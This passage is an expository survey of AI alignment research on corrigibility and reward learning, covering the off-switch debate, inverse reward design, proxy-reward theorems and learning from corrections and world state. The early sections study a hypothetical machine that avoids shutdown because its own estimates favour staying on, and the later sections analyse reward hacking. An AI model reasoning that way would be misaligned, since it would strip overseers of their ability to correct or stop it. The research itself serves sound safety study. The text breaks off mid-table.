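Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has a more general objection to deriving corrigibility from uncertainty. Its fullest statement is *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from around 2017 on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas.

The objection starts from the fact that asking for permission is only one way to learn. In the tins example, waiting for Ines's decision was worth 6 to the robot. If her old messages would tell it for certain whether she was attached to the tins, reading them and then deciding for itself would also be worth 6. If she sometimes makes the wrong decision, waiting is worth less than 6, so the robot would do better to decide without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this exception to their result.

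Arbital describes a machine with three equally likely candidate utility functions, which differ enough that no outcome is nearly the best for all three. The machine begins to pursue one. When its programmers move toward the shutdown button, it concludes that this function was wrong and assigns each of the other two a probability of 50%.

Suppose the machine achieves a value of 100 by pursuing the right function, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 60 by compromising, whichever function is right. People know what they want but are less capable than the machine, so they would achieve 70 on their own. Learning which function is right reduces the value achieved by 5.

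| Machine's choice | Average value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the two remaining functions | 50 |
| Compromise between them | 60 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 95 |

The machine stays on because of the last option. Without that option it would shut down, even though it is more capable than the people who would take over. It would still stay on if neither function were what people wanted, because the table contains only the machine's own estimates.

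A machine that can predict it will eventually learn enough to act alone already has a reason to protect itself, so it may resist before it has finished learning.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the right function impossible to learn, but that would also weaken the machine's reason to shut down. It was willing to do so only because it expected people to pursue the right function. If their behavior depends on which function is right, the machine can learn by watching them, and if it doesn't, the machine has little reason to defer to them. Doubt that no observation can settle has no effect in the end, because the machine averages over the remaining candidates, as the robot did with the drinks. Arbital concludes that the machine ends up with what amounts to a fixed utility function, T. It would even resist a change to its starting probabilities, because the new ones would lead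 it to something other than T.

Garber and colleagues agree about this final state. In later work on the off-switch game, they prove that a fully informed machine never needs to defer. The disagreement is about how close T will be to what people want.

### Whether the final model can be wrong

If T is exactly what people want, the machine no longer needs to defer, and Yudkowsky accepts this. According to Arbital, anyone who could specify starting probabilities that reliably led to the right T could simply build the machine and tell it to improve itself as fast as it liked.

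*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a CIRL machine never keeps running when a vigilant human would ask it to stop. The machine must know the hidden variable that the human knows, and everything else she has observed. It must be able to carry out the shutdown, and she must never request one unnecessarily. Because this guarantee relies on what the machine has learned, it can still hold once the machine is no longer uncertain. But designers want an off switch largely because they may have got the model wrong, and the proof doesn't cover that case because it assumes the machine knows the truth.

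CHAI had conceded this by 2020. In the progress report, Russell calls the off-switch result a "partial solution" to the problem of machines that resist correction, because the prior may be misspecified. He still thinks the paper made progress, partly by showing researchers which assumptions to debate.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about assistance games in comments that Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Russell said that the machine should start with a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. He said it could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the better ones a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that,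 under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write, the average of the remaining candidate objectives will then be far from human values.

A broad prior gives people more time to notice a problem, and as the reversed sign showed, a small probability on the right hypothesis can be enough to make a machine stop. But a broad prior can still leave out the truth. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. A prior made up only of utility functions, however many, would leave out the woman deciding whether to emigrate. Russell's progress report lists as open questions whether some universal prior could avoid misspecification, whether a computer could use it in practice, and whether weaker priors make machines safer but less useful.

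In his best reply in the exchange, Russell treats "keep observing" as another action in the off-switch game. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to object to. If it might do harm, the machine should propose it and let the person decide, for the same reason as with any other action. This exposes a gap in Arbital's example, where the machine takes the programmers' move to press the button only as evidence against the function it was pursuing. Their move is also evidence that staying on would be bad, because rational programmers who knew the machine's plans would have no reason to stop it if it was about to learn what they wanted and provide it.

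This works only if the machine has a candidate function under which staying on would be bad. Under both remaining functions in the table, staying on is worth 95 and shutting down 70, so the machine can explain the programmers' behavior only as a mistake, as Carey's faulty robot did. Real programmers may also know less than the machine about what it will do, which gives it another reason to discount their judgment. A person's action can still carry information late in the process, but what the machine can learn from that action depends on its model.

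Russell also argued that a small error need not matter. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one whose pursuit would give people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. This is true, but it defines a small error as one with small consequences. Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single character, yet it turns a loss of 50 into an expected gain of 54. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky showed how often a small mistake in a learned model would have small consequences.

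For Alexander, the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty about the objective does not by itself keep the machine correctable. Learning people's preferences could still be useful. Russell compares this learning to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them, but says nobody has found a rule that works.

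### Shutdown without doubt about the goal

Some later proposals don't rely on the machine being unsure what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result requires a machine that is already trying to optimize a human's utility, and building one is an unsolved problem. It describes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown and does not try to cause or prevent it. An extension of the method covers new machines that the original machine creates.

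*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from the task reward. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 across a class of POMDPs in which the machine can shut down or can tamper with its own reward. It therefore uses several reward functions in strict order of priority, and the machine considers the task only after satisfying the safety functions.

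*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for a machine with incomplete preferences that is neutral about how long it runs. Incomplete preferences make it harder to represent what a person wants, but in this design they would remove the machine's reason to resist shutdown.

A machine that accepts every shutdown command regardless of its beliefs would accept commands from people who shouldn't be giving them. A self-driving car built this way would shut down if the toddler it was taking to preschool told it to. To prevent this, its designers would have to decide in advance whose commands count and when. In an assistance game, the robot was supposed to work that out for itself.

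## Reading a written reward function as evidence

Carey's robot with the reversed sign did harm because it took its programmers' formula as the definition of what they wanted. But designers rarely write a formula with every situation the robot might face in mind. They try one in a few situations and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. The result is a proxy reward, a reward function that may differ from what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. It should trust the proxy in situations like those the designer tested and doubt it in new ones.

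### What a proxy tells the robot

The reward for a path ξ is again a weighted sum of features, w·φ(ξ). The designer has true weights w* in mind but cannot state them exactly, so she writes down proxy weights w̃ that work in a training environment M̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her as Boltzmann-rational, with reward functions as her options:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

φ̃ is the average feature total of the paths the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃. A proxy is therefore likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behavior there, and two proxies that lead to the same behavior are equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

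P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The normalizing constant Z̃(w) is the integral of exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. Suppose β is 1, the training map offers only a dirt path and a grass path, and the proxy sends the robot along the dirt. One candidate for the true reward gives 1 to dirt and 0 to grass, while another gives 5 to both. Without Z̃, the robot would consider the second candidate about 55 times better supported, although a designer with that reward wouldn't care which path the robot took. If the designer could choose between two proxies, one for each path, dividing by Z̃ would give the two candidates likelihoods of 0.73 and 0.5.

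Z̃ is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second replaces the integral over proxies with one over paths, as in maximum-entropy IRL. In the second, the robot plans with the given proxy in the training environment, computes the average features of its behavior, and runs IRL as if it had observed β demonstrations with those features. The robot uses a larger β when it has more trust in the designer.

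### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they call Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She checks her proxy on a map of dirt and grass, and does not anticipate the lava on the map where the robot is tested.

Since no training path crosses lava, the lava feature is zero whichever proxy the designer writes. Its weight drops out of both the exponential and Z̃. The proxy therefore gives the robot no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and the robot's belief about that weight does not change.

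Suppose the robot can reach the target over ten squares of dirt, or take a shortcut over four squares of dirt and two of lava. Each dirt square lowers the reward by 1 because crossing it takes time. The robot thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
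| Through the lava | −44 | −4 | 36 | −4 | −44 |

A robot that goes by the average drives into the lava, just like one that takes a proxy with a lava weight of 0 literally. As with the drinks, averaging over uncertain rewards amounts to being certain of their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample weights from its belief and choose the path that does best under the worst of them:

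ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

They also tried taking the worst case separately at each step, which is more cautious because different weights can apply on different squares. This was considerably more robust, probably because the planner then needs only one sampled set of weights that gives a terrain a low reward in order to avoid it. Taking the worst case over the whole path requires a single set that gives every dangerous terrain a low reward.

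Worst-case planning also requires a reference point. Adding a constant to every feature makes no difference to a robot that averages, but it can reverse a cautious robot's choice. If the designer measures features relative to one of two actions, that action scores 0 under all candidate weights. The other action's worst case is then negative unless every candidate favors it, so the robot nearly always picks the reference action. If the reference is the robot's starting square, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the average features from training, the robot tends to behave as it did in training, and this worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, and they expect the right reference to vary with the situation.

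The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment had four conditions.

| Condition | What the robot senses | What changes on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Lava appears for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Terrain readings from two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
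| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no indicator for lava | Lava produces an unfamiliar pattern of numbers |
| Classifier | The output of a program trained to recognize dirt, grass and target | The program has to call lava one of the three |

In the first two conditions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy reward function at random. In the other two, the proxy gave 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. For the raw observations, they fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. With no lava among the examples, the formula's value for lava was arbitrary.

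"Inverse Reward Design" shows in a bar chart how often the robot entered lava, but doesn't state the figures. With terrain indicators, the robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava reliably, while the literal robot often drove into it. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, even though nothing in the robot's input was labeled as lava. All the methods did considerably worse with the classifier, which had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as the target. The robot also had to work out its uncertainty from labels that left out much of the evidence.

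A robot that avoids whatever it cannot evaluate will also miss good things, such as a pot of gold. In the example above, the cautious robot always gets −10, even when the unfamiliar squares are worth 20 each. If it could ask the designer what those squares are worth, it would average about 7.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to making the method useful.

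### One reward for each environment

The same inference can make a reward function easier to write. A designer who tunes one function for several environments often finds that a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate proxy for each environment and had the robot combine them:

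P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

Each proxy is informative only about the features that matter in its own environment. A proxy written for a kitchen with a vase and no people can show how far the robot's arm should stay from the vase, and one written for another room can show how far it should stay from someone's head. This robot plans with the average reward, so the method makes design easier but doesn't make the robot more cautious.

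Ratner and colleagues recruited people online to compare designing a separate reward function for each environment with designing one jointly for all of them. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for a navigation task in five grid worlds, using both methods. In the second, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it much easier. In the grid worlds, the average rating for speed and ease was 5.49 for separate design and 2.35 for joint design.

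Some of this advantage might have come from the inference rather than the separate proxies. Ratner and colleagues checked by applying the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. The inference helped, but separate design still led to significantly less regret in both studies.

Further experiments with the grid worlds showed when dividing the problem is worthwhile. Separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of the five possible terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. Separate design saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. People took longer in environments where few reward functions would produce the right path, but a function that worked there was more informative for the same reason.

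Ratner and colleagues showed the participants the correct path and asked for a reward function that would reproduce it. A real designer has to imagine the correct behavior herself, and may get that wrong as well as the reward function.

### Asking about second-best choices

A proxy that works in training shows which option the designer thinks is best there, but little about how she ranks the other options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. A customer would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights for price and layovers until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight. She never thinks about overnight flights, so the program later buys her a cheap overnight ticket.

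Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In the example, it offers two that ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 ticket for an overnight flight, and the other an $8 ticket for a daytime flight. Neither is her favorite, but choosing the $8 ticket shows that she dislikes flying overnight. A single choice from five reward functions has only five possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can reveal her whole ranking, which has 120 possible orders.

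The program chooses the question Q that it expects to be most informative about the true reward r*:

H[answer | Q] − E[ H[answer | Q, r*] ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the program cannot predict her answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even with full knowledge of what she wanted, so the program avoids questions she would answer more or less at random. Besides offering a short list of reward functions, the program can fix most of the weights and ask her to set the rest.

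Mindermann and colleagues tested this on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and steering through a grid containing 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Well-chosen questions reduced regret further. But the designer was simulated, and its answers followed the Boltzmann formula with exactly the β used in the program's calculations, so the tests did not measure how well people would answer.

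These questions would not have helped in Lavaland because they are about behavior in the training environment, which has no lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that such questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature absent from that environment. The robot could ask about lava only if it noticed lava after leaving the training map, or if the designer's training environments included things she had not thought of.

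### Where the inference can fail

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say inverse reward design cannot be expected to work unless the robot gives some probability to a reward function close to the true one. If the robot represented each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would rank the terrains correctly. Mindermann and colleagues produced this kind of failure by making the true reward depend on combinations of features while their program assumed a weighted sum. The program became confident but still chose badly in new environments. A cautious planner would not have prevented this, because it guards only against rewards it still treats as plausible.

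The model of the designer can also be wrong. It treats her errors as independent, but a person may make the same mistake every time. If she writes reward functions for five rooms and each time forgets how much damage a robot arm can do to furniture, Ratner and colleagues' formula will count the omissions as five separate pieces of evidence that furniture hardly matters. The robot also needs to know which situations she had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that she tested the proxy on a map with lava, it will treat the lack of a penalty for lava as evidence that lava is harmless.

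Finally, the robot has to recognize what is new. It can't doubt its evaluation of lava if its sensors give the same readings for lava and dirt. But if the sensors give very detailed readings, almost every square will be unfamiliar in some respect, and a robot that avoids every unfamiliar square may not get anywhere.

### When a proxy leaves something out

A robot that takes an incomplete proxy literally may still do some good at first. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when further optimization must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Her proxy includes only J of them, with J < L. Resources are limited, so she cannot have as much as she likes of everything.

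Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Her proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

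| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Proxy utility rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could give up a little more of it to gain some of an attribute the proxy includes.

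This need not be disastrous, and in the table the loss is under 2. Their main theorem concerns worlds where sufficiently large changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. In such worlds, optimizing any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem therefore guarantees unlimited harm only if something the person cares about can get almost indefinitely worse.

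One remedy is to forbid the system to change the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. But in the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to improve anything, so utility stays at 16. It is also hard to build a machine that leaves a large set of things unchanged when nobody has listed them for it.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy as the world changes. At each point, she includes the attributes that would bring her the most extra utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worth improving, and she can stop the system at the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions improve the outcome if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. If the system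 might sacrifice a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, she is only safe if she switches it off immediately. In both cases the system must let her intervene, which was the subject of the off-switch game.

### Complete proxies and limited information

A proxy that includes everything a person cares about can still fail if it weighs those things wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, partly in response to Neth's criticism that the earlier model considered only omissions. In the recommendation example, a proxy that counts revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the other attributes would yield a true utility of about 10.3, which is worse than leaving out two of them.

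Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the person dislikes some efficient outcome, meaning one where no attribute can rise without another falling. For each efficient outcome, some proxy increases with every attribute and ranks that outcome best. Such a proxy at least never wastes resources, and it leads to the worst possible outcome only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

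Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with the true values almost everywhere. In a world that varies continuously, for any test that allows even a slight chance of disagreement, some proxy will pass and still rank the worst state highest, because it needs only a narrow spike there. They admit that such a proxy is not very natural, and their theorems show that bad proxies exist but not how often training would produce one.

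Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much information a safe proxy must contain. They assume a very capable agent whose proxy r̂ rates outcomes and never changes. Under their conditions,

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. V is the lowest average reward that counts as safe, and v is roughly what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary reward function. D measures how far apart V and v are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with those probabilities. Each outcome has at most probability p of being attainable. When p is small, the proxy must identify many good outcomes, because any one of them will probably be unattainable.

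The bound can be low. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than many photographs take up. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

Their theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward but still assumes that the groups are independent. Human preferences have more structure than this. Someone who dislikes one overnight flight will probably dislike most of them, and inverse reward design relies on such regularities when it infers weights for features.

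Planning cautiously in advance does not avoid the bound. The Lavaland robot that rates whole paths by their worst plausible reward also maximizes a fixed reward function, so the theorem would apply to it if the other assumptions held. Marklund and colleagues instead recommend limiting how hard the agent optimizes, for example by keeping its behavior close to a harmless starting policy. They prove that with any amount of information, however small, some proxy optimized to some level will do better than a policy chosen without information. They do not say how a designer could find that level. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it works, so she would have to specify less beforehand, but they leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

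## Learning goals from corrections, surroundings and other behavior

A robot that keeps learning people's goals while it works needs evidence that they can give without stopping to write a reward function. Between 2017 and 2020, CHAI researchers and their co-authors found such evidence in pushes on a robot's arm and in the state of a room. They also proposed a single formula for interpreting many kinds of behavior, and asked what a robot gains by learning and acting at the same time.

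### A push on the arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying Ines's mug from the cupboard to the table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. She pushes the arm down. Engineers have traditionally treated a push like this as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing all the way to the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that if a person has to intervene, the robot's objective is probably wrong, and the robot should use the push to correct that objective.

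They describe the robot's problem as a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ, the weights the person puts on features such as the mug's height. The reward also includes a penalty for her effort. Solving this exactly would take too long for a moving arm, so the robot keeps a single best estimate, θ̂. When she pushes, it bends its planned path ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push to get ξ_H, the path she seems to want. It then updates the weights and plans again:

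θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂ᵗ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ gives a path's feature totals, and α sets how far each push moves the estimate. Suppose the only feature is the mug's average height in centimeters, its weight starts at 0, and α is 0.02. If the planned path averages 50 and Ines's push bends it to 30, the weight becomes 0.02 × (30 − 50) = −0.4. Higher paths now score lower, so the robot plans a lower one. If that path averages 35 and she pushes it down to 30, the weight falls to −0.5. When she lets go, the planned and pushed paths are the same, so the weight stops changing.

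Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. In three tasks, the arm tilted a cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Each participant corrected both a learning arm and one that always went back to its original path. With the learning arm, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm did the tasks better (p < 0.0001 for all three measures). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find it any easier to predict. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to put it into another mode, where it did things correctly.

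The experimenters chose the objectives and showed participants the desired paths beforehand, so the study tested how well people could convey a goal they had been given. The robot's objective had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. With more features, a push can change several at once. If Ines accidentally tilts the mug while lowering it, the update rule will lead the robot to favor tilting. The same four researchers addressed this problem in a 2018 paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*.

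The shortcuts that make the method fast also limit what the robot can learn. It plans as if it will know θ at the next moment, so it has no reason to ask a question or try a path to see whether Ines objects. It also learns nothing when she leaves it alone, although that is some evidence that she is satisfied.

### An unbroken vase

A robot can also learn what people want from the state of their surroundings when it arrives. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. Suppose Ines sends her new robot across a room and forgets to mention the vase in the middle. She has been crossing the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

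The robot sees only the present state, s₀. For each candidate θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories τ that could have ended there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ)

To see how the evidence builds up, suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase knocks it over on half her crossings, and someone who does care knocks it over on one in twenty. The robot starts with even odds that a person cares.

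| Crossings so far | Chance the vase is intact if she doesn't care | Chance if she cares | Robot's probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 99.8% |

In a larger world, listing every history would take too long. Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which starts from a guess at θ and improves it step by step in the direction

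∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The last factor is the adjustment that IRL would make if the robot had watched history τ. RLSP averages these adjustments, weighting each by how probable its history is given the present state. It computes the average by dynamic programming instead of going through the histories one at a time. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one its designer specified.

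"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared a robot using RLSP with three others in small grid worlds. One followed the specified reward literally. Another was also penalized for any change to the features of the starting state, and the third for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Literal | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
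| Vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the way | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no specified reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
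| Vase far from the person's usual route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that avoided change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple world, RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that the person had been picking them, and it picked more. In the battery worlds, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that the person wanted the train to run and delivered the remaining battery, an action that both penalties discouraged. It also inferred that the person disliked having batteries around, since that would explain the missing battery almost as well.

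RLSP failed in the last test because the person's route never went near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she wanted it intact, as in the top row of the crossings table. When the robot did not know where she had started and considered every possible starting point, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long the person has been acting. It learns little if the time it assumes is too short. If the time is too long, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, if it sees that she has picked two apples and assumes she has had 100 steps to do so, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples.

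Shah and colleagues built these worlds to show the method's properties, and they gave the robot the relevant features and exact knowledge of how each world works. Without that knowledge, the robot would find it hard to tell what people had brought about from what would have happened anyway. The method also misses things that people want but did not arrange, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether a robot should take on tasks it has inferred, since it might pick apples when its owner has asked for something else.

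*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features and the known rules of the world with learned models that simulate a person's actions backward. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state. That state came from a policy that already performed the skill optimally, so it was much clearer evidence than a lived-in room.

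### One formula for many kinds of feedback

By 2020, researchers had a separate model for almost every kind of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan that derived the Boltzmann formula from a limit on people's average shortfall, brings the models together by treating each kind of feedback as a choice. The designer has to specify the set C of options the person had and a grounding function ψ, which links each option to the robot behavior it stands for. Grounding is necessary because the reward function rates the robot's paths and cannot rate a push or a sentence directly. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that the person chooses option c*:

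P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ_c exp(β r(ψ(c)))

If an option could lead to several paths, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Options | Grounding | What it implies if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | Each path stands for itself | No other path is better |
| Comparison | The two paths she sees | Each path stands for itself | The chosen path is at least as good as the other |
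| Correction | Every push she could have made | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push | No other push would have given a better path |
| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or finishing the planned path | Stopping is at least as good as finishing |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan note that earlier work had not spelled out how a robot could learn a reward from being switched off. Suppose the robot thinks that finishing its path is equally likely to be 2 units of reward better or worse than stopping, and β is 1. If Ines presses the switch, the probability that finishing was worse rises to 88%. The robot also learns from being left alone, because if she could have pressed the switch and didn't, the probability that finishing was better rises to 88%. Since the robot is learning about her reward function, it can avoid similar mistakes elsewhere as well as stop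 this time.

The formula also covers proxy rewards, where the options are the reward functions a designer could have written, and spoken instructions, where the options are the sentences a speaker could have said. If Ines tells a robot "Do not go into the water", it could obey by never moving. But she would probably have told it to stay still if she wanted that. By comparing her sentence with the others she could have said, the robot can work out that she wants it to go somewhere.

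A shared formula also lets the robot combine evidence by multiplying the probabilities of a demonstration, a push and a shutdown under each candidate reward, provided that they are independent once the reward is known. The robot can also calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative. In the simulated tasks that Jeon, Milli and Dragan tried, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better for later refinement. Two earlier research teams had chosen the same order by hand. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a way to combine several kinds of feedback for robots that people guide by touch.

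The way a person chooses to give feedback is further evidence of their goals. If Ines could have nudged the arm but reached for the switch, she probably thought a nudge would not be enough. Jeon, Milli and Dragan call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice, and say they noticed it only while developing the formula.

### Explanation and redescription

The formula adds little for demonstrations, because Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method was already an exact instance of it. Showing that a method fits the formula also proves little about the method, because a designer who can choose the options, the grounding and β can describe almost any behavior as a nearly rational choice. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), an earlier attempt at unification, has the same weakness. It casts IRL, inverse reward design, learning from comparisons, imitation and even debate,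 in which AI systems argue before a human judge, as instances of CIRL. Fitting all of these into one framework does not by itself show which of them will work.

The formula explains more when it changes how a robot should interpret evidence. If Ines can give a robot only +1 or −1, the robot shouldn't simply treat these as its rewards, because experiments have found that people praise and punish according to how well a robot does compared with what they expected. Jeon, Milli and Dragan therefore treat −1 as a choice of the behavior she expected, which would explain why she might stop praising a robot that performs as well as ever.

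The vase example fits the new formula less well. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the histories that lead to a room, whereas the new formula first averages the rewards of those histories and then compares the result with other rooms, so the two can support different conclusions from the same evidence. Treating the room as an option Ines chose is also a stretch, because she made many small choices rather than picking from a list of finished rooms.

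Someone still has to specify correctly which options the person had. Suppose a chair blocked the short way round the table when Ines demonstrated a route. If the robot assumes she could have taken the short way, it will conclude that she dislikes it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that robots often don't observe people's options, and that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

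### Learning and acting under one policy

Researchers can use any of these methods to estimate a reward function and then hand it to a separate planner. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, an essay by a former CHAI intern, describes a naive plan of this kind for advanced AI, in which researchers would apply IRL to a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, and then train a machine to maximize the resulting reward function.

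*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah and co-authors presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that December, compares such systems, which learn what a person wants before acting on it, with assistance. In assistance, a single policy both infers what the person wants and acts on it, according to the abstract of a Cambridge talk called *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*. The setup is the same as in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, with the person as part of the robot's environment.

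In one of the 2020 paper's examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and can't yet say which filling she wants. Suppose there are three equally likely fillings. Making the dough takes three steps, and filling and baking the pie take three more. She will be free to answer after three steps. The right pie is worth 20, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each step before the pie is ready subtracts 1 from the score.

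| Robot | Steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the filling and starts baking | 6 | 0.7 |
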